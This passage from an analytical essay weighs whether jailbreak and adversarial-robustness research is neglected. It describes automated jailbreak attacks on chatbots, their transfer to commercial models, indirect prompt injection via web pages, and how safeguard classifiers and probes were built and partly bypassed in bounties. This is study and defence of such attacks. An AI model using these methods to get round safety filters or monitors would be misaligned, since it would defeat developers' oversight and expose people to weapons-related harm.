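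Rando and colleagues discuss several opposing views. One is that preventing jailbreaks is conceptually simpler than classifying images, because a chatbot should never explain how to build a bomb, whereas a classifier has to return "guacamole" for some pictures and not for others. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions. Another view is that newer models are clearly harder to attack. The researchers accept this for typical attacks but think that resistance to the worst attacks has barely improved.

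The version accepted for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning has a blunter title, *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. In the 2025 abstract, Rando and colleagues warned that another decade of work "may fail" to produce meaningful progress. In the new abstract, they write that it "may be failing". The abstract's three main claims are otherwise the same, and it contains no new measurements to support the change.

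### Hard problem or poor testing

Little progress after so much work can mean that the problem is close to impossible, or that researchers wasted much of their effort because few of them could tell a good defence from a bad one. A newcomer should stay away in the first case, but a careful evaluator could be very valuable in the second.

Cotton-Barratt offers a way to put numbers on this. He considers a problem that takes some unknown amount of work to solve, where every order of magnitude up to a limit $y$ is equally likely. If people have already put in $z$ units of work without success, the chance that one more unit solves the problem is

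$$\frac{1}{z\,\ln(y/z)}$$

Suppose the limit is a million years of research and the field has already put in 10,000. The chance that another year solves the problem is then about 1 in 46,000. If nine-tenths of the past work taught nobody anything because the tests were faulty, only 1,000 years count, and the chance that another year of careful work succeeds rises to about 1 in 6,900, nearly seven times as high.

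Failure to solve a problem is evidence that it's impossible, but weaker evidence if much of the work was unsound. Suppose researchers began by thinking there was a 20% chance that a problem was impossible, and otherwise expected it to take at least 100 years of work. After 10,000 years of sound work without success, they should raise that chance to 33%. If only 1,000 of those years were sound, they should raise it to 25%.

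These numbers are all invented, and the model treats each problem as either solved or unsolved, even though robust accuracy can improve gradually. The most important question is how much of the past effort was sound.

Carlini's demonstration shows that even reviewers at a leading conference can miss a basic error, which supports the idea that good evaluators are scarce. But bad testing can't directly explain the plateau, which consists of the best defences that survived a standard attack. Faulty tests could still have slowed progress by sending researchers after methods that never worked, but after 2020 AutoAttack gave everyone a quick way to spot many such methods, and progress still levelled off. For small changes to images, a very hard problem therefore fits the record better than a shortage of evaluators does. Carlini suggested that the field might have chosen too hard a problem, because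 the attacker has complete access to the model and control over every pixel.

For language models, which have no equivalent of AutoAttack, a lack of visible progress is weaker evidence about whether progress is possible. Someone who designed a reliable test for one kind of attack would help everyone working on defences against it, and might also show that none of those defences works. Knowing that would help a developer decide whether to release a model, even if nobody ever found a better defence.

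Rando and colleagues want researchers to choose between two aims and say which they have chosen. One is to demonstrate attacks on real systems, where the harm is clear enough that it doesn't need an exact definition. The other is to understand the subject better by studying narrow, precisely defined problems. Carlini gave the alignment researchers the more drastic advice to avoid any problem that can't be solved without also solving adversarial examples. His advice supports people who prefer safeguards that still work when a model can be fooled.

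### What experts thought $10 million could achieve

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked researchers to compare robustness with other areas of AI safety and security. They invited 515 people, of whom 53 rated at least one of 105 areas between December 2024 and March 2025. Respondents rated an area's importance by how far they agreed that solving its main problems would significantly reduce the risk of AI causing more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage, and its tractability by how far they agreed that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. Both scales ran from 1 to 5, with 3 as neutral.

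O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two average scores and ranked the 76 areas that had enough answers.

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Oversight and monitoring of language-model agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 | 4.25 | 4 |
| 25 | Improving evaluation robustness | 3.80 | 4.07 | 15 |
| 42 | Output-based adversarial training for more robust alignment | 3.80 | 3.60 | 5 |
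| 51 | Defending against jailbreaks and prompt injections | 3.75 | 3.25 | 4 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 | 3.00 | 4 |

Prompt injections are instructions that an attacker hides in material a model will read, such as a web page. Work on small changes to inputs, the field's traditional subject, scored near the bottom, while work on jailbreaks and on adversarial training aimed at alignment scored somewhat higher. Someone who considers the traditional subject a distraction would expect this order. All three areas scored below monitoring and control, which fits the case for other safeguards.

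With four respondents, though, the ranks are sensitive to individual scores. If one respondent had given perturbations one more point on both scales, its rank would have risen from 65th to 56th. Respondents chose which subjects to rate, and O'Brien and colleagues asked them to stick to their own areas of expertise. If people tend to favour their own subject, a neutral score from specialists is more discouraging than the same score from non-specialists.

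The tractability scores also combine the difficulty of the problem with the size of the field, which the logarithmic formula separates. At $250,000 per researcher per year, $10 million would pay for 20 people for two years. Adding 20 people to a group of 100 produces a gain of $0.18k$, while adding them to a group of 5,100 produces $0.004k$, about a forty-seventh as much. Respondents could therefore have given perturbations a low score because the problem is hard, or because $10 million would add little to a field that is already so large. Either is a reason for a newcomer to look elsewhere, but only the first would apply in a small field.

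Improving evaluation robustness has a stronger result, with 15 respondents and one of the higher tractability scores. The area covers tests of AI systems in general, so this result only indirectly supports the view that people who can test defences are especially valuable. O'Brien and colleagues found a broader preference for this type of work, with nine of the top 15 areas involving evaluating, detecting or monitoring harms.

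### Training, credibility and influence

A researcher who joins the field might persuade colleagues to study different attacks. She might also learn skills she can use on another problem, or earn a reputation that makes machine learning researchers take her seriously. 80,000 Hours suggests counting such benefits, including building a movement around an issue, as part of a problem's scale.

Image classifiers have one clear advantage for training researchers, which is that an expert can find out in days whether a defence works, so a student gets quick and reliable feedback on her mistakes. Suppose she has ten years to work and the carry-over share is 0.02. If she goes straight to the neglected threat model, she adds $k/200$ a year. If she first spends two years on image classifiers, where she adds almost nothing, she has eight years left, and the training is worthwhile only if it makes her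 at least 25% more productive in each of them. That seems plausible if she wants to test defences, but less so if she wants to build them, because the methods she would learn have mostly failed.

The value of credibility is harder to estimate. Carlini opened his talk to alignment researchers by saying that he was probably among the people in the room who knew least about alignment, but his record of breaking published defences gave them a reason to listen. Mainstream colleagues might likewise listen to a safety-motivated researcher with a similar record. But few people have such a record, and a reputation in interpretability or computer security could also be useful.

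Influence on colleagues is the one benefit that grows with the size of the field. With the earlier figures of $n = 100$ and $M = 5{,}000$, if a new benchmark raises the carry-over share from 2% to 3%, it adds the equivalent of 50 people to the neglected threat model. The benefit is $k\ln(250/200)$, or about $0.22k$, while one more person working on the threat model directly adds $0.005k$. A researcher with a 1-in-45 chance of creating such a benchmark would do about as much good by trying as by working on the problem directly. In a mainstream field of 500, the same one-point rise would add the equivalent of only five people.

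The calculation assumes mainstream researchers would not have changed direction without her. Many have already followed commercial demand from image classifiers to language models. If they were going to move anyway, a benchmark that only encourages the move adds little. She has a better chance of making a difference by working on a threat model with no obvious commercial demand, but she would then have less to offer the colleagues she hopes to persuade.

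## Whether mainstream robustness work carries over

Mainstream researchers can help with jailbreaks without studying them. They may invent methods that also work on language models, learn skills they later use on other problems, or set testing standards that a newer field adopts. How much of this happens depends on how chatbots differ from image classifiers as targets.

### How text differs from images

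Schwinn and colleagues define robustness by the largest change that an attacker can cause in a model's output:

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\, C(x)}\; d\big(f(x),\,f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $f$ is the model and $x$ the original input. The set $C(x)$ contains every altered input the attacker may use, and $d$ measures how much two outputs differ. To measure robustness, a researcher has to define $C$ and $d$ and then find or approximate the maximum. These steps are manageable for an image classifier but difficult for a language model.

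| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted inputs, $C$ | Pictures very close to the original | Any text |
| Difference between outputs, $d$ | 1 if the label changes, 0 if it doesn't | How harmful the answer is, which people may dispute |
| Finding the maximum | Many small steps along the gradient | A search among separate words, where small steps don't exist |

The limit on $C$ matters most for defences. Some researchers can prove that no permitted change will alter a classifier's label. Each proof covers only small changes to one image, so it has no obvious counterpart when an attacker can type anything. Even for images, most of these methods failed to scale to large datasets or needed far more computation.

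Borderline answers are not the only problem with $d$. Schwinn and colleagues point out that some robustness tests count reproducing copyrighted text as a failure. Some developers never trained their models to withhold such text, so their models fail even when nobody attacks them. The score then reflects both what the developer wanted the model to refuse and how well its refusals survive an attack. Image classifiers rarely have this problem, because people agree that a picture of a panda should be labeled "panda".

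The search is harder for text, which consists of tokens (words or pieces of words), because the gradient is a much worse guide to choosing tokens than to changing a picture. A model with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens can receive about $10^{90}$ different strings of 20 tokens, but a picture has even more possible versions.

Researchers also have less access to the leading language models, because the companies behind them keep the weights private. Those who studied image classifiers usually had the weights, and they followed Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the attacker knows how it works. If an attack on a private model fails, an outsider can't tell whether the model is robust, whether a separate filter blocked the attack, or whether someone who knew more about the system would have succeeded.

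### From image attacks to chatbot attacks

Researchers had written automated attacks on text models for years before chatbots became popular, mainly to make classifiers mislabel a passage or to make a model produce a chosen phrase. In June 2023, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested whether two of these attacks, ARCA and GBDA, could make a chatbot use a particular toxic word (*Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*). The attacks could add 30 tokens to an otherwise harmless conversation. The table gives success rates for the easier of two set-ups.

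| Model | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, with no training as a chatbot | 84% | 16% |
| LLaMA, trained to chat but not to avoid harm | 61% | 10% |
| Vicuna, trained to chat and to avoid harm | 8% | 1% |

Either Vicuna's training had made it robust or the attacks were too weak to find its faults. To tell which, Carlini and colleagues borrowed a technique that other robustness researchers had developed for checking attacks. They used brute force to build a set of problems on GPT-2 that they knew had solutions, then ran the attacks on those problems. ARCA solved 11.1% of them and GBDA 3.1%. Given ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. An attack that misses most of the solutions known to exist can't show that a model is safe, so Vicuna's good results were very weak evidence of robustness.

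By contrast, the mainstream field's main attack carried over almost unchanged to chatbots that accept pictures as well as text, at least when the attacker had the weights. Carlini and colleagues attacked four open-source chatbots of this kind with the same repeated small steps that Mądry and colleagues had used on image classifiers in 2017, and they succeeded every time. In *Are aligned language models adversarially aligned?*, a talk about this research, Carlini said that simple image attacks worked "out of the box".

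Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would also succeed. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presented one. It used a program to search for a string of text that would make a model comply with many harmful requests. The attack got Vicuna to carry out 99 of 100 harmful behaviours. In a stricter test, where the model had to produce an exact harmful sentence, the attack succeeded 88% of the time. AutoPrompt, a similar method from 2020, succeeded 25% of the time, and two other earlier methods never succeeded.

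Zou and colleagues then tried prompts developed on small open models against commercial chatbots that they could reach only through the public service.

| Commercial model | Highest reported success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 84% |
| PaLM-2 | 66% |
| Claude | 2.1% |

Szegedy and colleagues had found in 2013 that images altered to fool one network often fooled others, and the same was now happening with text. Transfer rates may have been highest for OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers and so resembled those models. If so, the result depended partly on which open models happened to be available in 2023.

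Zou and colleagues wrote that every main element of their attack already existed "in very similar forms" in earlier literature, and that combining them carefully made the attack reliable. This is good evidence that mainstream attack research carried over to jailbreaks, but also evidence that only a small part of it did, because the closest predecessors were text attacks and most of the field was studying images. AutoPrompt had been public for three years before anyone made a similar method work reliably on a chatbot that refuses requests.

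The 2023 results don't describe current models. Developers soon updated some of their models to resist these attacks, and Schwinn and colleagues could not tell whether the models had become more robust or only harder to test. By early 2025, researchers had reached success rates near 100% by combining automated search with handwritten prompts, which drew little on research on images.

### Defences carried over less well

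Developers of image classifiers almost never use the best defences from the research literature. Zou and colleagues say this is because the defences take too much computation, make the model noticeably worse on ordinary pictures, and usually stop only a narrowly defined kind of attack. Companies with chatbots have the same reasons to hesitate, and their models are more expensive to retrain.

Adversarial training is especially awkward for text. It needs fresh attacks throughout training, and each automated text attack is a long search. One way round this is to skip the text and attack the model's activations, the lists of numbers that it computes internally as it reads a prompt. Activations vary continuously, as pixels do, so the defender can write down nearly the same problem as for images:

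$$\min_{\theta}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}\; L\big(\theta,\; h_\theta(x_i)+\delta_i,\; y_i\big)$$

Here $x_i$ is a harmful request, $h_\theta(x_i)$ is the activations it produces in a model with weights $\theta$, and $y_i$ is the refusal the developer wants. The attack is now a change $\delta_i$ to the activations, no larger than $\epsilon$, that makes the refusal as unlikely as possible. The developer also has to train on ordinary requests, because otherwise the model could do well by refusing everything.

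This restores the limit on the attacker and the small steps, so the 2017 method works again, and a few gradient steps replace the long search. But users can't alter a chatbot's activations directly. Some changes within the limit correspond to no possible prompt, and some prompts produce changes that exceed it, so a model that resists every permitted $\delta_i$ may still fail on an unusual request.

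Schwinn and colleagues consider attacks on a model's internals mostly useful as a development tool, because they require access to the weights. They also report that simple changes to an attack had already broken some of the best language-model defences. The adversarial training formula has carried over, but it doesn't guarantee protection against the attacks that users can make.

They were more hopeful about filters that read a user's request or the model's answer, citing strong experimental results up to 2025. Both Anthropic and OpenAI now use such filters on their most capable models. Image researchers had also tried to detect altered inputs, but mostly failed because the changes were so small. Checking the classifier's output didn't help, because the label "ostrich" looks the same whether it is right or wrong. An answer that explains how to make a weapon is recognisable as harmful whatever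 prompt produced it, so the most promising recent defence uses a feature of language that image researchers didn't have.

### Redwood's injury classifier

Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, tried adversarial training on a filter of this kind before ChatGPT existed. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) wanted methods for situations where a single failure could be catastrophic. They used physical injury in fiction as a harmless stand-in for catastrophe. One language model read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. A second model, the classifier, rejected the new sentence if it described someone being injured, and the first model tried again.

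The classifier learned first from 166,210 labelled passages, mostly fan fiction. The researchers then collected passages that described an injury but that the classifier had rated safe, and trained it again on those. There were three rounds of this:

- Contractors wrote 1,492 training passages by hand, most of them attempts to fool the classifier.
- GPT-3 paraphrased earlier successes, which gave another 12,514 passages.
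- Contractors produced 4,904 more with a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements.

Contractors using the tool needed 13 minutes to fool the original classifier, while an automated attack on an image takes seconds. At the contractors' rate, the last round alone would have taken over 1,000 hours.

| | Original classifier | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
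| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary test passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless test passages rejected | 25.5% | 24.5% |

The training roughly doubled the time an attacker needed, to about 44 minutes (plausibly anywhere from 31 to 67), without making the filter reject more harmless text. Readers liked the filtered stories about as much as the unfiltered ones, so a very strict filter did little harm to the quality of the stories. Ziegler and colleagues warned that this might not hold for other kinds of writing.

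Finding a failure with the tool took twice as long, but that is still not very long. For a contractor paid $30 an hour, the cost per failure would rise from $6.50 to $13. The ordinary test showed no improvement because misses were already too rare to compare. Both classifiers let through about 20 injuries per million passages, which is good for most purposes but far from zero.

The remaining failures tended to be milder. In a sample of ten passages that had fooled the original classifier, the worst implied that a character had lost a hand. The worst of ten that fooled the final classifier only hinted that someone's father had died. But when the researchers attacked the final classifier themselves, they found failures with direct injuries, partly because they used different tricks from the contractors. The time contractors took to fool the classifier therefore overstates how hard it was to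 fool. Redwood staff wrote later in 2022 that they had fallen well short of their aim and still saw failures in random samples.

### Whether Redwood repeated mainstream work

In 2023, critics of Redwood on the Effective Altruism Forum called this outcome "wholly unsurprising". They argued that hundreds or even thousands of researchers had tried to defend models for nearly a decade, and the best classifiers still misclassified more than half of the pictures in one standard test after changes that a person could barely see.

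A commenter, Dan H, thought this was the wrong comparison. Researchers at Meta and elsewhere had already been asking people to find passages that fooled text models, which was much closer to Redwood's project. Dan H guessed that perhaps 100 papers had done something similar, but still considered the approach underexplored and was glad that Redwood had tried it. Dan H also asked whether, if Redwood's project counted as exciting alignment research, the researchers at Meta had been doing alignment research too, even though they weren't motivated by existential risk.

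Another commenter replied that the goals weren't identical and strongly rejected the idea that Redwood had duplicated earlier work. Dan H agreed that it hadn't, recalling that Redwood had started with an easier task, pursued it more thoroughly and aimed for an extra "nine" of reliability, such as 99.99% instead of 99.9%.

The paper supports this middle position. Ziegler and colleagues say their approach most resembles an earlier project in which people repeatedly attacked and repaired an offensive-language detector. They add that most such projects used tasks where an unaided person could easily fool the model. Redwood's classifier became so hard to fool that the contractors needed a tool. So the basic method came from mainstream research, but the reliability standard and the tool were closer to new.

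The critics compared the project with work on images, where defences had failed for nearly a decade. That record would make success less likely, but it would not make a new attempt redundant. An outside adviser to the project replied that almost any ambitious project looks doomed in hindsight. He defended the choice of problem but thought the team should have given up on its methods sooner. Part of the delay came from not knowing the literature. In follow-up work, the team spent a few weeks stuck on what turned out to be a standard problem, because nobody on the team knew about the mainstream results that could have helped.

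### Testing standards and people

The lessons about testing have carried over better than the defences. Researchers learned from image classifiers to design a new attack for each defence, and that a defence that depends on secrecy will probably fail. Both rules apply to chatbots. Researchers also learned to check an attack on problems with known solutions, and Carlini and colleagues relied on this technique for their main result about text.

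Some practical checks carried over badly. If an attacker may change a picture without limit, the attack should always succeed, because the attacker can swap in a different picture. If a test shows the attack failing, the test must contain an error. Schwinn and colleagues explain that this check doesn't work for chatbots, because in early 2025 even unlimited automated attacks often failed without considerable human effort. So a failed attack on a chatbot could mean a faulty test, a weak attack or a good defence.

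Independent checking may also become rarer. When the field worked mainly on images, outside researchers got past more than 50 published defences, often with existing attacks. Schwinn and colleagues doubt that anyone will do the same for language models, because the models are expensive to run and the attacks are inefficient. Public rankings helped standardise tests for images, but a language model's score can change with the software version or the formatting of the conversation.

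Some researchers propose going back to narrow problems that anyone can score. For example, a developer could train a model to keep a password secret unless the user enters a hidden phrase. A successful attack is then easy to recognise, and everyone knows that one exists. These researchers also discuss the objection that image researchers chose a narrow problem too, and that classifiers that resisted small pixel changes still failed on simple changes of colour or weather. Measurable progress on a narrow problem may therefore not be relevant to broader ones.

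Skills seem to carry over best. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr co-wrote both the June 2023 paper that showed existing text attacks were too weak and the July paper with an attack that worked. Someone with Carlini's background in image classifiers can recognise a bad test in a new field within weeks. Two people are too few to generalise from, though, and a specialist in mathematical proofs about pixel changes would have less to contribute. Researchers who move are also then counted under direct work instead of mainstream work.

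### An estimate of the carry-over share

One way to estimate the share is to ask how much extra work jailbreak researchers would have needed if the mainstream field had never existed. Suppose mainstream researchers had put in 10,000 years of work by 2023, equivalent to 1,000 people working for ten years. The table gives a low and a high guess of how much work this saved jailbreak researchers.

| What carried over | Low guess, researcher-years | High guess, researcher-years |
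|---|---|---|
| Attack methods | 40 | 300 |
| Defence methods | 0 | 100 |
| Testing standards | 40 | 300 |
| Training of people who later moved | 20 | 300 |
| Total | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of 10,000 years | 1% | 10% |

The low guesses assume that a small group could have rediscovered the important ideas fairly quickly. Ten people might have developed the basic attacks, which look simple in hindsight, in four years. The low guesses also assume that ten people each saved two years of training by learning on image classifiers first.

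People who guess high assume that the ideas look simple only in hindsight. Researchers learned how to test defences by breaking dozens of them, and somebody had to invent those defences first. On this view, even failed work on images was useful because it showed researchers in the next field which mistakes to avoid. Without that work, 60 people might have needed five years to learn the same lessons.

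It therefore seems reasonable to estimate that 1% to 10% of mainstream work carries over to jailbreaks, with about 3% as a single best guess. With the earlier figures of 100 direct and 5,000 mainstream researchers, a newcomer would add between a sixth and two-thirds of what she would add if nothing carried over, and at least eight times what she would add if everything did. Treating the whole field as irrelevant is therefore a mistake, but a smaller one than counting every paper on adversarial examples as a reason not to work on jailbreaks.

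The range is a judgement and could easily be wrong by a factor of three at either end. It also describes past work, and another year of research on small pixel changes will probably help less than the average past year did, because the basic attacks and testing rules have already carried over. The share is much higher for attacks that use pictures, where the standard image method worked immediately.

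There is even less evidence on whether mainstream work carries over to AI overseers. Mainstream methods helped build Redwood's filter, which was an overseer because it checked another model's output, but the attackers in that case were people. When the target is a reward model, the attacker is a training process that may run for weeks, and neither the image attacks nor the 2023 text attacks were designed to imitate that.

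## Whether language-model jailbreaks are still neglected

Jailbreaks are the usual counterexample to the claim that adversarial robustness is crowded. In 2022 there were thousands of papers on image classifiers and only a handful on stopping language models from giving dangerous help. Much of that gap has since closed, because companies now sell access to models that strangers try to misuse every day. The remaining gaps are more in testing defences and getting companies to use them than in inventing attacks.

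### Who opened the subject

Redwood Research trained its filter for fictional injuries before ChatGPT came out in November 2022, with the explicit aim of avoiding catastrophic failures. Few people then had a reason to work on anything similar. Once anyone could use a chatbot, several groups started looking for attacks within months. Members of the public shared jailbreaks online. Greshake et al. (2023), mostly computer-security researchers in Germany, showed that instructions hidden in a web page or document could take over an application built on a language model, an attack now called indirect prompt injection. Carlini et al. and Zou et al. published their automated attacks the same year. Both teams included Google researchers and academics, and Zou's also included people from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risk.

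In 2024 Mazeika and colleagues, several of them at the same nonprofit, released HarmBench, a standard test with 510 harmful behaviours and 18 attack methods. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) described filters that Anthropic had built to stop jailbreaks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked a dozen published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025). *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, July 2026) compared the safeguards of competing companies.

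| Work | Institutions and support | Stated motive | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, 2022 | Redwood Research, a nonprofit | Reliability where one failure could be catastrophic | Roughly doubled the time people needed to fool a filter |
| Greshake and colleagues, 2023 | German security researchers in universities and industry | Security of applications built on language models | Text hidden in outside data could control an application |
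| Carlini and colleagues, 2023 | Google DeepMind and universities | Measuring how safety training holds up against worst-case inputs | Existing text attacks were too weak to show whether chatbots were robust |
| Zou and colleagues, 2023 | Carnegie Mellon University, Center for AI Safety (which also gave computing power), Google DeepMind, Bosch | Showing that safety training could be bypassed automatically | One search method worked on many models |
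| Mazeika and colleagues, 2024 | Center for AI Safety and universities | Making attacks and defences comparable | A shared test that other groups adopted |
| Sharma and colleagues, 2025 | Anthropic, with the testing company Haize Labs | Keeping weapons knowledge from non-experts | Filters blocked over 95% of automated jailbreak attempts |
| Nasr and colleagues, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, ETH Zürich and others | Correcting weak tests of defences | Bypassed all 12 defences they tried |
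| Timm and colleagues, 2026 | FAR.AI, a nonprofit | Comparing safeguards against weapons and hacking | The cost of a jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold |

Safety-motivated researchers were early to study language-model jailbreaks, but others soon began studying them too. Even without this early work, someone would probably have automated jailbreaks by 2024, since the main components were already public.

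Motive made more difference to what people chose to defend. Sharma and colleagues aimed their filters at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and say they did the work to meet commitments in Anthropic's safety policy. A company worried mainly about bad publicity would more likely have started with insults and sexual content. HarmBench influenced the wider field, since Nasr and colleagues, who came largely from three competing companies, used it to test defences against jailbreaks. Eight well-known papers can't show how many researchers were in each camp, but they suggest that people in both camps started jailbreak research together.

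### Growth of the literature

The best published count comes from the security company Palo Alto Networks. In *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers dated from the start of 2023 to mid-2026. Of these papers, 712 described jailbreaks and 192 described prompt injections.

That is an average of about 266 papers a year. If each paper took one person between six months and two years of full-time work, as in the earlier estimate for the whole field, about 130 to 530 people worked on these attacks full-time. A newcomer would then add between 0.2% and 0.8% to the effort. The true number of people is probably higher, since Iyer and colleagues took their papers from a database with no published rules for inclusion and put the wider literature on language-model security at 10,000 papers or more. The earlier illustrative figure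 of 100 direct researchers is therefore too low for jailbreaks in 2026.

Much of the new work repeats earlier work. The attack by Zou and colleagues appears in 376 of the papers under 29 different names. About 27% of the attacks newly reported in the second half of 2023 added something new to Iyer and colleagues' classification, and the share then settled at around 18%. Iyer and colleagues warn that the program's mistakes may have affected these figures, and novelty is a poor measure of value. Still, a newcomer who invents one more jailbreak has perhaps a one-in-five chance of adding a new kind of attack.

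The subject has also shifted towards commercial concerns. The share of distinct attacks that get a model to produce forbidden text fell from 92% in late 2023 to 74% in early 2026. The share that hijack a model's tools or the system around it rose from 5% to 16%, as companies began to sell agents that can read email, edit files and run programs.

### Who pays for language-model security

Large security companies have entered the market by buying AI-security start-ups. Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025. In September 2025 F5, which sells network equipment and software, agreed to pay $180 million for CalypsoAI. By comparison, the 600 safety researchers counted earlier would cost $150 million a year at $250,000 each. The CalypsoAI price covers customers and products as well as research, but it gives an idea of how much commercial money is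 available.

Developers pay outsiders to attack their models. Anthropic offers bounties for universal jailbreaks, which are methods that work on most harmful requests in a subject. Its first programme offered up to $15,000. A later one, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program*, raised the maximum to $25,000, and Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* now offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that extracts dangerous biological information. These are maximum prizes, so they are weak evidence of total spending, but the increase suggests that Anthropic finds such jailbreaks either harder to get or more valuable.

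OpenAI also devotes computing power to the problem. It built an automated attacker called GPT-Red and trains its models to resist the attacks that GPT-Red finds.

Governments pay for testing too. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body set up in 2023, has examined more than 30 leading systems and has a team that tries to break their safeguards. It works with Anthropic and OpenAI, and in May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft that includes safeguard testing.

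### How safeguard classifiers work

The main new defence descends from Redwood's filter. Anthropic's staff begin with a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. In the company's example, recipes for mustard are allowed but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model not trained to refuse then writes thousands of questions and answers covering the whole list. Other programs translate and reword them, or turn them into jailbreaks. Smaller language models train on the results, with many harmless examples so that they don't learn to block every mention of chemistry.

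In the 2025 version, one filter read the user's prompt and another read the answer. Chatbots show an answer while they are still writing it, so the second filter couldn't wait for the end. After each new token $w_t$, it estimated the chance that the complete answer would turn out to be harmful, and it cut the answer off as soon as

$$p(\text{harmful}\mid w_1,\dots,w_t) > c$$

A lower threshold $c$ stops more dangerous answers but also interrupts more harmless ones. The filter can't take back what the user has already seen, so it has to act before the dangerous details appear.

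Anthropic first tested a very strict prototype. It invited 405 people to a bounty programme, and 183 took part. They had to find one method that would get the guarded model to answer ten forbidden questions in detail. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, nobody had succeeded, though some people extracted part of the information. However, the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be usable.

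Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a later, cheaper version of the filters reduced the success rate of 10,000 automatically written jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. This version refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests, a difference too small to be statistically significant in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

People were harder to stop than the automated prompts. In February 2025 Anthropic put a guarded model online for a week and invited the public to try to make it answer eight questions on chemical weapons. The filters held for five days. By the end, four participants had got through all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak and another with a method Anthropic considered borderline. Anthropic paid the four winners $55,000 in total. The 339 participants had spent about 3,700 hours between them, so the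 payout came to about $15 per hour of testing.

The demonstration was easier than a real attack in two ways. Participants learned immediately from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a would-be poisoner would have to try the recipe. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, although on a live service it could have patched them or investigated the accounts that repeatedly triggered them.

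### The second generation

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic fixed a weakness in this design. The output filter classified each answer without the question as input, but some answers are recognisably harmful only alongside the question. The new "exchange classifier" takes both as input.

Attacks on the old filters also made the model less accurate. Claude Opus 4 normally answered 74.2% of a set of difficult science questions correctly, but only 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. A jailbreak that reduces accuracy this much may be of little use to someone building a weapon, though Cunningham and colleagues expect attackers to find methods that reduce it less.

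It uses a larger model to read the answers than the old output filter did, which made the system about 50% more expensive, so the team arranged the checks in two stages. A cheap filter reads all the traffic and passes anything suspicious to a better one. If the better filter costs 1 unit per exchange, the cheap one costs about a third as much and passes on about a tenth of the traffic, so the average cost per exchange is

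$$\tfrac{1}{3} + 0.10 \times 1 \approx 0.43$$

The final version replaces the lightweight filter with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of activations the chatbot already computes while writing its answer. The probe adds almost no computation and passes on about 5.5% of the traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, an eighth of what it was.

Training a probe raises a difficulty that comes from reading answers as they appear. Suppose two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to describe a weapon. If the probe learned to give every token the label of the whole answer, it would rate the shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. To avoid this, the training weights the error at each token $t$ by

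$$w_t = \frac{\exp(\bar z_t/\tau)}{\sum_s \exp(\bar z_s/\tau)}$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the probe's suspicion averaged over the last 16 tokens, and $\tau$ controls how sharply the weights favour the most suspicious places. Harmless openings then count for almost nothing. But if the probe is confidently suspicious anywhere in a harmless answer, it pays a heavy penalty, as it should, because one false alarm would cut the answer off.

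The probe also makes different mistakes from a separate filter model. Two filter models ranked jailbreak attempts more similarly than a filter and the probe did, and combining the probe with one small filter stopped more attacks than combining two filters. Greenblatt's plan for catching plotters relied on monitors that don't all fail together. These results give that idea some support, though only on jailbreaks that Anthropic had already collected.

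The table compares the systems. A serious failure is an attack that got harmful answers to more than five of the eight test questions.

| System | Added cost, as a share of the first generation's | Serious failures | Attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
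| Final version with probe | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The fall in cost is the clearest result, while the gain in robustness is less certain. At the first generation's failure rate, testers would have found about 3.7 serious failures in 198,000 attempts on average, and one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The three newer systems together had 8 failures in nearly a million attempts, compared with about 19 expected at the old rate, so as a group they do seem more robust. But even that comparison is rough, because the prizes and questions changed between some of the tests.

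Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported a year earlier. But they measured a refusal rate of only 0.073% in their own copy of the older system, so the new design accounts for a small part of the improvement.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in an estimated 1,736 hours. Experts working outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and a lot of effort. This is a reason to be careful with any report that no one found a jailbreak, because the people who answer a public bounty may not be the best attackers.

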